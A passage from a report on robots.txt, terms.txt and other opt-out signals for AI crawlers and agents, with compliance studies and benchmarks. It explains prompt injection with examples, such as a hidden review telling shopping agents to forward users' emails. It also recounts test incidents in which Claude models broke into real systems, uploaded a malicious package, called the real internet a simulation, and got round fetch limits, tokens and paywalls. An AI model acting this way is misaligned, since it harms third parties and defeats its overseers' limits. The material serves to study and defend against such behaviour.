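| OpenAI | GPTBot: a disallow rule means that the site's content should stay out of training | OAI-SearchBot: a disallowed site does not appear in ChatGPT's search answers, except perhaps as a navigational link | ChatGPT-User: robots.txt rules "may not apply" |
| Anthropic | ClaudeBot: obeys robots.txt | Claude-SearchBot: obeys robots.txt | Claude-User: obeys robots.txt |
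| Google | Google-Extended: a name that owners can use in robots.txt to control training | Googlebot: always obeys robots.txt on automatic crawls | Google-Agent and others: generally ignore robots.txt |
| Perplexity | No crawler for training foundation models | PerplexityBot: owners can block it in robots.txt | Perplexity-User: generally ignores robots.txt |

The entries for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google come mainly from their own documentation. Siteline describes Google-Extended, which also covers grounding (using web pages to support a model's answers). The Perplexity entries follow Temso's summaries of Perplexity's documentation.

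OpenAI's documentation used to apply robots.txt to all three of its bots, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*. The current wording is that the rules "may not apply", which is hard for an owner to act on because OpenAI does not specify when they do. Search Engine Journal points out that owners who disallow both OAI-SearchBot and ChatGPT-User to keep AI traffic out lose their place in ChatGPT's search results. The restriction on user-triggered fetches may still have no effect.

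Anthropic's policy shows that a company can apply robots.txt to fetches made at a user's request. When a site blocks these fetches, users cannot have their assistant open its pages, and the site may become less visible in user-directed searches. Anthropic's promise covers three named bots, however. It deals separately with the browsers it hosts for Claude to use on someone's behalf, which identify themselves as Claude-Agent. Google's equivalent, Google-Agent, is on the list of fetchers that generally ignore robots.txt. These hosted browsers can fill in forms and press buttons, so a site's refusal matters more for them than for software that only reads pages.

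On 30 October 2026, Anthropic also began to recognise a "no AI training" signal based on the IETF's draft preference statements, and it is introducing this gradually across its services.

Under the draft, a refusal normally prevails when signals conflict, but Anthropic lets a rule that names ClaudeBot override the general signal, regardless of which is stricter. An owner who allowed ClaudeBot by name years ago and now adds a general refusal of training would still be allowing ClaudeBot. Anthropic's documentation also includes an example file that names ClaudeBot only to slow it down, but Anthropic doesn't explain there whether such an entry would override a general refusal. An owner who wants to refuse is safest disallowing ClaudeBot by name.

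### Choices for the developer

A developer can build the check into the software that fetches pages or leave it to the model's judgement. The robots.txt check obviously belongs in the fetching software, which can download the file, find the longest matching rule and, if the rule disallows the request, refuse it before the model is involved. The software also applies the rules consistently, however many pages the agent fetches. But it covers only the requests that pass through it, and an agent that can also run commands or operate a browser may have another way to reach the same page.

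Some restrictions have no fixed format. A hotel's terms might forbid automated bookings, or a government form might require the person making a statement to submit it personally. Applying these rules requires understanding ordinary language, so in practice the model has to do it. Its judgement can vary from one attempt to the next, and the task it has been given can conflict with the rule.

A developer can also put a check between the model and all its tools. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes one that blocks a flagged action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Anthropic introduced it after its models broke into outside systems during tests, not to enforce robots.txt. A similar check could also enforce protection signals whichever tool the agent uses, but something would first have to find the signal, and the check would need a way to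 recognise actions that conflict with it.

The developer must then decide what the agent should do when the answer is "unknown". Under robots.txt, the absence of a rule means access is allowed, which is reasonable for reading a public page. It is a poor default for submitting a form or changing a record, where a wrong guess does more harm and may be impossible to undo. A developer could therefore let the agent read a site that has no signal but not act on it. The software also needs to distinguish a site with no signal from a failed check, as the robots.txt rules do for a missing file and a server error.

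Asking the user makes sense when the user can supply what a site requires. In Chowdhury's design, a site can reply with a price for the user to accept or decline, or demand proof that the user has authorised the agent to read subscribers' articles. But if a site disallows agents, the user cannot waive that refusal, and is likely to say yes if the agent asks "Shall I continue anyway?" The agent should instead tell the user about the restriction and look for the information elsewhere. Too many questions would also train people to approve requests without reading them.

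A log should show what the agent had received before it acted. It should record the signal exactly as the site sent it, the result of the check, the action that followed, and the time of each. The model's explanation is useful but cannot replace the site's replies, because it may be wrong.

Searching the logs takes a lot of work. For Anthropic's September 2026 report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, staff first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of tests. They later found that the scan had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth break-in. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, and the first stage flagged 9.2 million (about 2%) for Claude to review. A developer that recorded each refusal in a standard form could find ignored signals with a much simpler search.

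### Files written for agents

Robots.txt deals with fetching, but an agent can also log in, post a comment or buy something. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents*, by Marro and colleagues, proposes a file called agent-permissions.json in which a site lists the interactions it allows. The file can also direct agents to the site's API, an interface meant for software. Marro and colleagues hope that site owners who can state such rules will block only the agents that break them instead of every agent.

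How well this works depends on the rule. Fetching or browsing software could enforce "agents may not press this button" without involving the model, but enforcing "agents may not post misleading reviews" requires judging whether a review is misleading. As with robots.txt, compliance is voluntary.

The llms.txt file gives language models a guide to a site's content, while ai.txt lets a site state which actions AI systems may take. Chowdhury's comparison finds that neither file verifies who is making a request or enforces anything.

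Chowdhury's own proposal, terms.txt, tries to do both by combining a public file with checks on the site's server. A version for the invented cooking site might contain:

```
Path: /recipes/
Unsigned: allow
Purpose: search allow
Purpose: train-ai charge 0.005 USD/request

Path: /members/
Unsigned: challenge
Purpose: agent charge 0.02 USD/request delegation=read:members
Purpose: train-ai deny
```

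A search engine may fetch the recipes for free. A company that wants them for training pays half a cent a page. Nobody may train on the members' pages, but an agent can read them for two cents each if it has a delegation token. This is a signed statement that a particular user has authorised that company's agent to read the pages. The token identifies the user to the site only by a pseudonym, and another company cannot use it if it is stolen.

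An exchange goes through these steps:

1. The agent reads terms.txt and sends a request that names the company operating it, its purpose and the use it intends. The company's digital signature covers all of this and is valid for no more than five minutes.
2. The server checks the signature and makes sure that nobody has sent the same signed request before.
3. It compares the declared purpose with the terms for that path, then checks any token or payment.
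4. If everything is in order, it sends the page with a signed receipt. Otherwise it replies with a code: 402 means that the agent must pay, 401 that the signature is no good, and 403 that the terms forbid the request.

The receipt records the company, the declared purpose, the version of the terms, the page and the time. The server adds each receipt to a log in which every entry depends on the previous one, so later alterations can be detected. If a company promised to use pages only for reference and then reproduced them in full, the site could prove what the company had promised.

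Chowdhury acknowledges that a signature proves who declared a purpose but not that the declaration is true, and that after a page leaves the server, only audits and contracts can limit what happens to it.

The system also gives companies a reason not to sign their requests. In the cooking site's file, as in Chowdhury's sample, the first path allows unsigned requests. A company that signs and admits that it is training a model has to pay, while one that sends no signature gets the same recipe for free. Chowdhury acknowledges that the system cannot force anyone to sign and suggests that sites demand signatures on costly paths. That would protect those pages, but ordinary visitors' browsers do not sign their requests, so a site could hardly demand signatures for pages it wants the public to read.

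Chowdhury runs 24 checks each time he tests the prototype, which is about 600 lines of code. Some cover mistakes in an earlier version, which could accept two identical signed requests if they arrived at the same moment. Checking a signature added 0.20 milliseconds to a request, and the full process for a paid page added 0.65 milliseconds. The server's capacity fell from about 15,900 requests per second to 1,400 for paid pages, which is still more than most websites need. The tests ran on a single machine without encryption or real internet traffic.

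These results show that cost is unlikely to be the obstacle, but not whether AI companies would sign their requests. Chowdhury proposes a test: if sites that publish terms and issue receipts see no change in companies' behaviour within a year, the incentive to comply must come from something else.

### Signals and prompt injection

An agent has to disregard most of the instructions it finds on web pages. In a prompt injection attack, someone places text where an AI system will read it, to make the system follow their instructions. For example, a product review might contain a hidden instruction for shopping agents to forward their users' emails. Developers therefore train agents to treat text on a page as information, not orders. But a protection signal is also text from a stranger, and it works only if it changes what the agent does.

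OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution both describe how the companies' models should treat instructions in the material they read. The 2025 versions of the Model Spec give no authority by default to quoted text, files or tool outputs, which include web pages, but a developer or user can delegate authority to them. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, similarly has Claude treat instructions in documents, search results and tool outputs as information. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should not simply carry them out, but should take into account that the email contains them when deciding how to serve the people it is working for. The constitution also asks Claude to remain considerate towards people whose instructions it does not follow.

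That example leaves room for protection signals. A museum visitor who sees a "no photography" sign puts the camera away because the museum is entitled to make that rule. The same visitor would ignore a sticker on a bench asking for credit card numbers. The visitor considers who put the notice up, whether they had any right to, and what would happen if he complied. An agent can use the same considerations:

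| What the agent finds | Effect of complying | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| A disallow rule in the site's robots.txt | The agent leaves a page alone | Comply |
| A notice beside a form that AI agents may not submit it | The agent stops before acting | Comply and tell the user |
| A reader's comment claiming that the whole site bars AI | The agent gives up on a site whose owner may welcome it | Check the site's own file |
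| A line on a product page telling AI not to mention a safety recall | The user gets a misleading answer | Ignore it and report the recall |
| A demand for the user's email address as proof of permission | The agent discloses private data | Refuse and tell the user |

Restrictions are generally safer to obey than other instructions, because a false one usually deprives the user only of some information. But the recall example shows that obeying a restriction can still do harm. A site's owner has a fair claim to limit the agent's access to the site, but not to limit what the agent may tell its own user.

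The text's location also matters, because anyone may be able to post a comment on a page, but only someone who controls the server can change robots.txt.

Agents can obey signals with less risk of prompt injection if the signal's text never reaches the model. Ordinary software reads the file, converts it to "allowed", "disallowed" or "unknown", and applies the result. An attacker who controls the file can then cause a false refusal but cannot use it to give the model instructions. If the agent pastes the whole file into the model's input, an attacker can hide an injection there. Formats with a small, fixed vocabulary therefore suit this approach better than permission files written in ordinary sentences.

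*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, a system designed to separate untrusted text from an agent's decisions altogether. One model turns the user's request into a program without seeing any web pages. A second model reads the pages but cannot use tools, and software checks each action against security rules. In a standard set of tests, CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

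CaMeL's separation would also make a written notice on a page less effective, because the model that plans the actions never reads it. A developer who wanted such an agent to respect protection signals would have to look them up separately and add them to the security rules. This is more work than hoping the model notices a warning, but it makes the signal a defined part of the system, and the agent then follows the developer's rule rather than a stranger's order.

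### Break-ins during Anthropic's tests

Anthropic's September report gives the most detailed public evidence of how agents treat signs that a system is off limits. It covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. Each began as a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model had to find a secret on a fictional company's computers. The instructions did not specify which systems were in scope and stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. The models ran without the usual safeguards against hacking.

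In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One of them leaked a password, which the model used to enter a security company's database. Throughout the incident, the model described the internet it was using as a simulation.

The evidence available to the model, however, suggested that it was acting on real systems. Anthropic showed each piece of tool output separately to other copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly identified signs of the real internet in only 1% of its actions. It could recognise the evidence but usually failed to do so in the middle of the task. This is a good reason to have separate software or a fresh copy of a model interpret a protection signal,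 without seeing the history of the task that the signal would interrupt.

Recognising that the target might be real was not enough to stop Mythos 5. Anthropic replayed the moment when the model was about to commit to the upload and added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it acted outside its permitted environment in about 45% of replays with or without these signs. It gave up that route to the upload only when a line in the tool output stated plainly that the host was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to do it in 22% of replays.

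That result suggests that a standard, unambiguous signal could work better than clues an agent has to interpret. The plain statement also arrived through a tool, as a website's signal would. However, it stated a fact about the host and contained no request or instruction for the model. Anthropic did not test a refusal from the system's owner.

Timing made a large difference as well. Anthropic inserted a reminder, written as a message from the user, that only systems named in the task were in scope:

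| Model turns between reminder and action | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| One | 55% |
| Two | 45% |
| Three | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

An agent that reads a site's rules once, at the start of a long job, may therefore pay less attention to them by the time they matter. Checking the rules again just before each important action should help. These percentages may overstate the effect of a protection signal, because the reminder came from the user, and a website's notice would not have the user's authority over the model.

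In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was in scope because it had the same name as the fictional one. This resembles a faulty binding, except that the model misapplied a permission rather than a refusal. The model went ahead significantly less often when Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised.

An agent that is refused access needs a way to end its task without being penalised for a justified stop, because a system that counts every unfinished task as a failure gives it a reason to carry on. Anthropic tested such an option in replays of an internal research model that had begun attacking its target's neighbours after the target shut down. The model was given a command for ending the task if the environment had failed, and was promised no penalty for justified use. When replays started from the point where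 the model discovered the shutdown, it used the command within four turns every time. When they started from the later point where it was debating whether the internet was real, it used the command within ten turns in 40% of replays.

Monitoring had a related weakness. One of Anthropic's monitors read the models' written reasoning after the event. It classified the behaviour as causing no real harm because of Mythos 5's claims about a simulation. Monitors that could block actions as they happened detected the behaviour reliably in tests.

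These experiments included no robots.txt file, preference statement or emblem, so they do not measure how often agents obey one. They also began with tasks that asked for hacking, and many of the figures come from replays of a single transcript, which another AI system graded. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. In a simulated version of the scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time.

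Not every incident resulted from a misconfiguration. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a similar exercise, again without the usual safeguards. In nine of 43 runs (21%), the model acted beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

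### Working around restrictions

The cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) are less dramatic but closer to what a commercial agent might do. Anthropic sorts them into four categories, in which Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its own fetching tool. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

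In the link-shortening cases, the limit was in the fetching software, where it should have been more dependable than the model's judgement, but the model found a route the limit did not cover. Software that enforces a site's refusal has to apply it to the page the agent finally reaches as well as the address it first requests. The model also needs to understand that a refusal from its tool is a reason to stop. Otherwise it may treat the refusal as a technical fault and try to fix it.

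These cases are worse in one respect than ignoring robots.txt, because a token or a fee blocks access, while robots.txt only asks visitors to stay out. A model that works around a paywall to finish a task might well ignore a text file that cannot block it, but it might also respect a clear written refusal more than an unexplained obstacle. Anthropic's examples do not settle this, and they give no failure rate because they leave out how often Claude met a restriction and stopped.

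Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact and were significantly less severe than the earlier break-ins. Some involved websites run by American federal, state and local agencies, which Anthropic notified. It withheld the organisations' names and many details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

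## Measuring whether crawlers and agents comply

Anyone with a website can check part of a company's promise to obey robots.txt, because every fetch leaves a line in the server's log. The line gives the time, the page, the visitor's network address and the name the visitor supplied. Researchers have compared such records with sites' rules in three ways:

| Design | What it can show | What it misses |
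|---|---|---|
| Change robots.txt on a working site and watch the log | Whether a bot behaves differently when the rules change | Bots that hide their names, and how bots treat other kinds of site |
| Build a test site and wait for crawlers, or send AI agents to it | Which request followed from which question | How the same software treats well-known sites |
| Count requests across thousands of sites on a large network | Scale and trends | Why a visitor requested a page, and sometimes who the visitor was |

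All three track a page only until it leaves the server, so a log cannot show whether a company later trained a model on it.

### Changing the rules on working sites

In *Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives* (2025), Kim, Bock and colleagues report the largest experiment on working sites. They used their institution's web logs to track 130 bots that identified themselves, and many that did not, over 40 days. During the experiment, they published successively stricter robots.txt files. One set a delay between requests, another allowed access to only one part of the site, and the strictest disallowed all access.

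Compliance fell as the rules grew stricter. Crawlers that collect data for search-engine optimisation (helping websites rank higher in search results) complied most. AI search crawlers rarely checked the file.

To score a bot under the total ban, the researchers divided its requests for robots.txt by all its requests, since that file was the only thing it could still properly fetch. A bot that requested robots.txt 40 times and other pages 10 times scores 40/50, or 0.8. The score depends heavily on how often a bot rereads the file, as three invented bots show:

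| Requests for robots.txt | Requests for other pages | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

The bots in the top two rows fetched the same number of forbidden pages, but one looks far more compliant. Reporting that number beside the score would correct this impression.

Bots can also obey a lenient rule by accident. One that visits once an hour satisfies a 30-second delay without reading the file, but fetching even one page would break a total ban. Some of the drop in compliance may therefore come from how easy each rule is to satisfy. Comparing each bot's behaviour before and after the rule change helps to separate accidental from deliberate compliance. Researchers also have to allow for the 24 hours during which a crawler may properly keep using an old copy of the file.

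### Test sites

Liu, Luo and colleagues built two small websites whose robots.txt files refused AI crawlers (*Somesite I Used To Crawl*, 2024; extended version presented October 2025). One file disallowed every crawler with an asterisk, and the other listed the AI crawlers by name. Nine AI crawlers visited unprompted over six months. Seven obeyed, including those that OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Apple and Meta use to collect pages. Bytespider, from TikTok's owner ByteDance, read the file and ignored it. ChatGPT-User, which is supposed to act only at a user's request, visited once without reading the file, and the researchers could not explain why.

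Of the 21 working crawlers on their list, 12 never visited the site, so the test provides no evidence of whether those 12 comply. Tests that wait for crawlers to visit often have this weakness, because most crawlers are unlikely to visit a new, unimportant site.

Liu and colleagues triggered visits from AI assistants by asking them to open a page. In November 2024, the assistants built into ChatGPT and Meta's products both requested robots.txt and obeyed it. Of the 23 crawlers the researchers identified behind other companies' apps in ChatGPT's store, one read and obeyed the file and 20 never requested it. The apps' requests came from those companies' servers, so OpenAI's policy did not cover them, although a user might reasonably assume that it covers everything inside ChatGPT.

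For *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) ran a newer test between September and November 2026. They put a tag in every address they gave to an AI service so they could trace each page request to that service, whatever name it used. They also hid unguessable codes in the pages, so an answer containing a code showed that the service had read the page.

| Service, reached through its developer interface | Name it gave | Median requests per question | Did it request robots.txt? |
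|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT-User | 1 | No |
| Anthropic | Claude-User | 1 | Yes, within the hour before 99.9% of page requests |
| xAI | An ordinary Mac browser | 6 | None that the researchers could trace to it |

The test sites' robots.txt allowed every crawler, so the experiment can show which ones read the file but not whether they would obey a refusal. Anthropic's fetcher could read a refusal and carry on. OpenAI's fetcher cannot obey a file it has not read, unless it relies on a copy that another OpenAI crawler collected. That is unlikely, because OpenAI says the rules "may not apply" to these fetches. The evidence about xAI is weaker, because a request for robots.txt could not carry the researchers' tag and xAI's fetcher would have looked like any other browser.

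The two teams' results suggest that ChatGPT's assistant stopped consulting robots.txt sometime between late 2024 and late 2026, which matches the change in OpenAI's documentation. The comparison is not exact because the teams accessed the assistant in different ways. Behaviour can also change within days. Until 15 October 2026, Anthropic's fetcher ignored "no-store", a header asking recipients not to keep a copy of a page. From 17 October, it fetched such pages from the test sites again for every question.

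Chen and colleagues also found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI answered one customer's question from a page they had fetched for another. OpenAI kept its copies for about half an hour, and the other two kept theirs for a day or more. A page could therefore be quoted hours after its owner added a refusal, with no new request in the site's log.

### Who is really visiting?

A server log records whatever name a visitor gives, and anyone can write a program that uses the name of OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot. If an impostor ignores robots.txt, a researcher who trusts the name will blame OpenAI. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) reports that Kim and colleagues attributed some of the apparent misconduct in their data to such impostors.

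A few impostors can badly distort a crawler's measured violation rate. Suppose a log contains 10,000 requests in the name of TrainBot, and 500 of them are for disallowed pages. TrainBot appears to break the rules 5% of the time. But its operator publishes the network addresses it uses, and 600 of the requests, including 450 of those for disallowed pages, came from other addresses. Excluding them leaves 50 violations in 9,400 requests, or about 0.5%.

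False names can also make a company's compliance look better than it is. A study that identifies AI crawlers by name would count none of xAI's requests, which came from more than a thousand networks. Chen and colleagues checked 100 of those networks by hand and found that only 38 belonged to hosting companies. To a site owner, requests from the rest would look much like traffic from people at home.

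Published address ranges help identify crawlers, but not every operator publishes them. Nine of the 21 crawlers on Liu and colleagues' list had published ranges at the time. For the others, the team searched the internet for reports of the same crawler using the same addresses. An agent that runs on its user's own computer sends requests from the user's connection, so there is no company address to publish.

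Web Bot Auth identifies a bot by a digital signature instead of its IP address. As Chowdhury describes it, the operator publishes a public key at an agreed place on its own website, and its bot signs each request and names that website. An impostor can copy the name but not the signature, and the operator can change addresses without telling anyone.

An IETF working group adopted the proposal on 1 September 2026, agreeing to develop it into a standard. Cloudflare already has a programme for agents that sign their requests and an older one for registered bots, according to *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026). There seems to be no published figure for the share of AI traffic that carries a signature. In November, *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) still called verifiable identity "the next problem" for a web that agents use.

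A valid signature proves which operator sent a request, so researchers can attribute a violation to the right company. But an unsigned request in TrainBot's name may come from an impostor or from TrainBot itself, unless its operator has committed to signing every request.

*Proof-of-Agentness* notes that a signature does not show whether an AI model was involved in a request, since an ordinary script could use the same credentials. This hardly matters for robots.txt, because the operator is responsible for the request either way.

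### Traffic figures from companies

Companies that handle traffic for many websites have by far the largest samples, and most of them also sell a remedy. TollBit sells publishers a paywall for bots and sells AI companies licensed access to pages. It regularly reports how often AI bots fetch pages that robots.txt disallows:

| Period | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Last quarter of 2024 | 3.3% | Requests by AI bots |
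| Second quarter of 2025 | 13.26% | Requests by AI bots |
| Last quarter of 2025 | 30% | Scrapes by AI bots |
| First half of 2026 | About 15% | Identified page-fetching agents on European sites |

TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) gives the figures for 2024 and mid-2025, and Digiday reported the one for late 2025. PPC Land (2026) took the latest figure from TollBit's *State of the Bots* (2026). That figure covers only Europe and leaves out training crawlers, so it does not show that violations halved.

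The steep rise described earlier could come from a change in the mix of traffic, even if no crawler became less compliant. Suppose ordinary crawlers take disallowed pages in 2% of their requests and user-triggered fetchers do so in 50%. If the fetchers grow from 5% to 50% of the traffic, the overall rate climbs from 4.4% to 26%, even though the rate for each group stays the same.

*Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a study of how online shops treat AI agents, cites network data showing that user-triggered crawling grew more than fifteenfold during 2025. Digiday reports that ChatGPT was the worst offender in TollBit's figures for late 2025. If most of ChatGPT's requests came from ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages when a user asks for them, TollBit was counting as violations many fetches to which OpenAI says robots.txt rules may not apply. Those fetches would not be evidence that OpenAI broke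 a promise.

Data from Cloudflare, which sells bot blocking and runs a service that charges crawlers for pages, has led to two very different figures for bots in general. Bots made 57.5% of requests for web pages in June 2026, according to Fortune (2026), but only 35.49% of web requests from July to September, according to TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026). The figures probably differ because the second also counts requests for images, fonts and scripts, which browsers load when a person opens a page but many bots skip. If a human visit generates about two and a half times as many requests as a bot's visit, 57.5% of page requests becomes 35.5% of all requests.

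Growth figures need similar care. According to Fortune, HUMAN Security, which sells bot detection, reported that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms rose 7,851% in a year, to almost 80 times its earlier level. That growth started from a small base, and training crawlers still made up 67.5% of AI-driven traffic.

Like these totals, the rate at which servers turn bots away doesn't measure compliance. SEOmator, a search-optimisation company, analysed Cloudflare data in its *Monthly AI Crawler Report* (2026) and found that 13% of AI bots' requests received code 403 ("forbidden") in November 2026, up from 5.9% in January. Some of those bots may have been ignoring robots.txt, but firewalls may also have blocked bots whose requests robots.txt allowed.

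### How many sites send a signal?

In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Longpre and colleagues audited some 14,000 websites whose text appears in widely used training collections. They found that restrictions on AI rose rapidly during 2023 and 2024, and that a site's terms of service often conflicted with its robots.txt.

How common refusals are now depends almost entirely on whose websites one counts:

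| Websites | When | Share that disallowed an AI crawler |
|---|---|---|
| 2,551 of the most popular sites | By October 2024 | 12–14% |
| 37,904 other popular sites | By October 2024 | 8–10% |
| 3,179 reputable news sites | 2025 | 60.0% |
| 493 misinformation sites | 2025 | 9.1% |
| 569 startups | October 2026 | 3.2% (training crawlers) |
| 4,468 robots.txt files in a Cloudflare scan | 30 November 2026 | 21.5% (GPTBot only) |

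Liu and colleagues, whose study provided the data on popular sites, also found that 484 sites removed their restrictions on GPTBot between August 2023 and October 2024. Many belonged to publishers that had just signed licensing deals with OpenAI.

The news figures come from Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues, who sorted the sites using Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that rates news outlets. The share of reputable sites that refused at least one AI crawler rose from 23% in September 2023 to nearly 60% in May 2025, while the share of misinformation sites that did so hardly changed. Misinformation sites were also less likely to have a robots.txt file, and the percentages in the table exclude sites without one.

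These refusals change the mix of sites that obedient crawlers can read. Misinformation sites made up about 17% of the 3,971 working sites in the study. A crawler that avoided every site refusing any AI crawler would be left with 2,018 sites, 31% of them misinformation sites. This is an extreme case, since most crawlers need to obey only the rules addressed to them. The sample also does not represent the web as a whole. Popularity may also explain part of the difference, because bigger sites have more staff to maintain such rules.

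Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, randomly sampled young software and finance companies backed by the investor Y Combinator. Of the 569 sites with a readable result, 102 mentioned an AI crawler by name, but only 18 blocked a training crawler and three blocked an AI search crawler. Counting every mention as a refusal would have overstated the number of sites blocking training crawlers more than fivefold. Startups mostly want attention, so their low rate of blocking is little evidence of what publishers do.

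All four authors founded Elementera, which funded the work and sells measurements of how visible companies are in AI answers. They therefore stand to gain when site owners think about AI search. However, they fixed their method before collecting the data and released each site's results without its name, so others can recalculate the totals.

In the Cloudflare scan reported by SEOmator, only 12.8% of files disallowed GPTBot on 5 October. A jump to 21.5% in eight weeks is surprisingly large. Thousands of owners may have decided to block GPTBot, but a hosting platform changing its default file, or a change in the sample, could produce the same increase.

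Even reading the files correctly takes care. Liu and colleagues estimated that the program used in an earlier study misread about 10% of them, an error that study's authors have since corrected. Zyte, which sells web scraping, found in its *State of Web Access 2026* (2026) that three in ten sites both allow and block the same bot in different places. It would be wrong to count such sites simply as open or closed.

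### People who send no signal

Owners who send no refusal signal may simply have been unable to send one. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists who share their work online and found that about 59% had never heard of robots.txt. After the researchers explained it, 75% of that group said they would probably use it, although 77% doubted that AI companies would respect it.

The researchers then examined 1,182 artists' websites. More than three quarters used one of eight hosting companies. Only one of those, the paid version of Wix, let customers edit robots.txt directly, and none of its customers in the sample had done so. Squarespace offered a simple switch to refuse AI crawlers, which 49 of 293 artists (17%) had turned on. Carbonmade refused two AI crawlers by default, so all its customers sent a refusal, possibly without knowing it.

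Hosting companies' defaults determine much of what a survey of robots.txt finds. They also weaken the case for treating a missing restriction as consent, since many people who would refuse don't know how to or can't.

### Testing agents

Researchers have published far fewer tests of agents than of crawlers. Imperial, Slate and Kolt (2026) describe *ScrapeBench* as the first benchmark of whether agents comply with websites' scraping policies. They collected the rules of 1,895 popular English-language sites, of which 1,626 prohibited scraping in their terms of service or robots.txt. They then asked six AI models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to scrape each site's landing page. They counted an agent as compliant if it fetched nothing from a prohibited site except the site's rules. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested.

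With a plain request, xAI's Grok complied 11% of the time and the other five models almost never did. When the request included links to the rules, GPT-5.2 opened robots.txt every time and the terms of service 83% of the time, but complied on only 14% of sites. Pasting the full text of the rules into the request raised compliance to more than 70% of sites for GPT-5.2, Claude and Gemini.

These rates do not measure compliance with robots.txt, because on 1,024 of the prohibited sites only the terms of service ruled out scraping. An agent that obeyed robots.txt perfectly but never read the terms would have scored 37%. In about 70% of the cases where agents gave a reason for scraping a prohibited site, they said robots.txt allowed it and did not consider the terms.

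The lowest scores still imply that agents disregarded robots.txt. A model that complied on 5% of 1,626 sites refrained from scraping 81 of them. Even if all 81 were among the 602 sites whose robots.txt prohibited scraping, it fetched pages from the other 521, or 87%. But Imperial and colleagues counted a file as prohibiting scraping if it barred an AI crawler by name, such as ClaudeBot. AI companies and publishers dispute whether a rule for a training crawler binds an agent fetching one page for a user.

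A high score can also be misleading, because an agent that refuses everything complies everywhere. The benchmark therefore includes 269 sites that do not prohibit scraping. An agent that refused at random would hold back equally often on both kinds of site, so the difference between the two rates shows how well it tells them apart:

| Who, and what the request included | Held back where prohibited | Held back where not prohibited | Difference in percentage points |
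|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, a reminder to follow the rules | 40.1% | 16.4% | 23.7 |
| Claude, the full text of the rules | 83.6% | 8.2% | 75.4 |
| Gemini, the full text of the rules | 75.2% | 1.5% | 73.7 |
| Claude, an instruction to ignore the rules | 99.7% | 98.5% | 1.2 |
| People, no mention of rules | 48.9% | 38.9% | 10.0 |
| People, the full text and a strong legal warning | 65.1% | 45.8% | 19.3 |

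Claude had its highest compliance rate when it was told to ignore the rules, but this was also when it was worst at distinguishing between sites with different policies. The instruction seems to have led it to treat the whole task as suspect, and it refused almost regardless of the site's policy. The human comparison group was 180 paid participants who decided whether to press a button in a web app. They were more cautious than the models when nobody mentioned rules, but not much better at distinguishing the sites.

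*ScrapeBench* gave the models only a bare tool for fetching pages, so it measures their judgement. A commercial product may check robots.txt in its own software before the model receives anything, as Anthropic's fetcher appears to do. Chen and colleagues measured the behaviour of products, so a product could do well in one study and badly in the other.

### What a better test would need

A convincing test of agents would combine the two approaches. The tester would build pairs of websites, identical except that only one carries a refusal, and send complete commercial products to both. The refusal would need to mention agents acting for users explicitly, so that there was no dispute about whether it applied. Tags like those Chen and colleagues used would identify each visitor.

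The tasks should include actions as well as reading, such as submitting a form or making a booking on a site that bars agents from doing so. Some sites should also offer another way to reach the same page, such as a copy at a second address, so that the tester can see from the log whether an agent stops when it is refused or looks for a way round. The tester would own all the sites, so a wrong action would harm nobody.

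Hidden codes could test compliance with part of the IETF's draft vocabulary. A page could allow fetching but refuse ai-use, which means feeding its text to a generative model. If a tester asked a question and the answer contained the page's code, the text must have reached the model. Training is harder to test because months may pass before a new model appears, and that model may not repeat the code.

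By the usual statistical standards, a tester needs about 435 runs of each product to reliably distinguish one that complies 95% of the time from one that complies 90% of the time. The tester would also have to repeat the tests regularly, since companies change their fetchers without notice.

Digital emblems could go through the same kind of trial before anyone relies on them. A tester could put emblems on half the machines in a closed network, release an automated tool that is supposed to spare marked machines, and count the marked machines it damages and the unmarked ones it leaves alone.

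## Enforcing a web opt-out by blocking or by law

Suppose the owner of the cooking site sees in the server log that TrainBot is fetching recipes that robots.txt disallows. The owner can keep evidence, complain, block the crawler, charge for access or sue. Most owners will stop well before suing, but good records kept from the start make each later step easier.

### Keeping evidence and complaining

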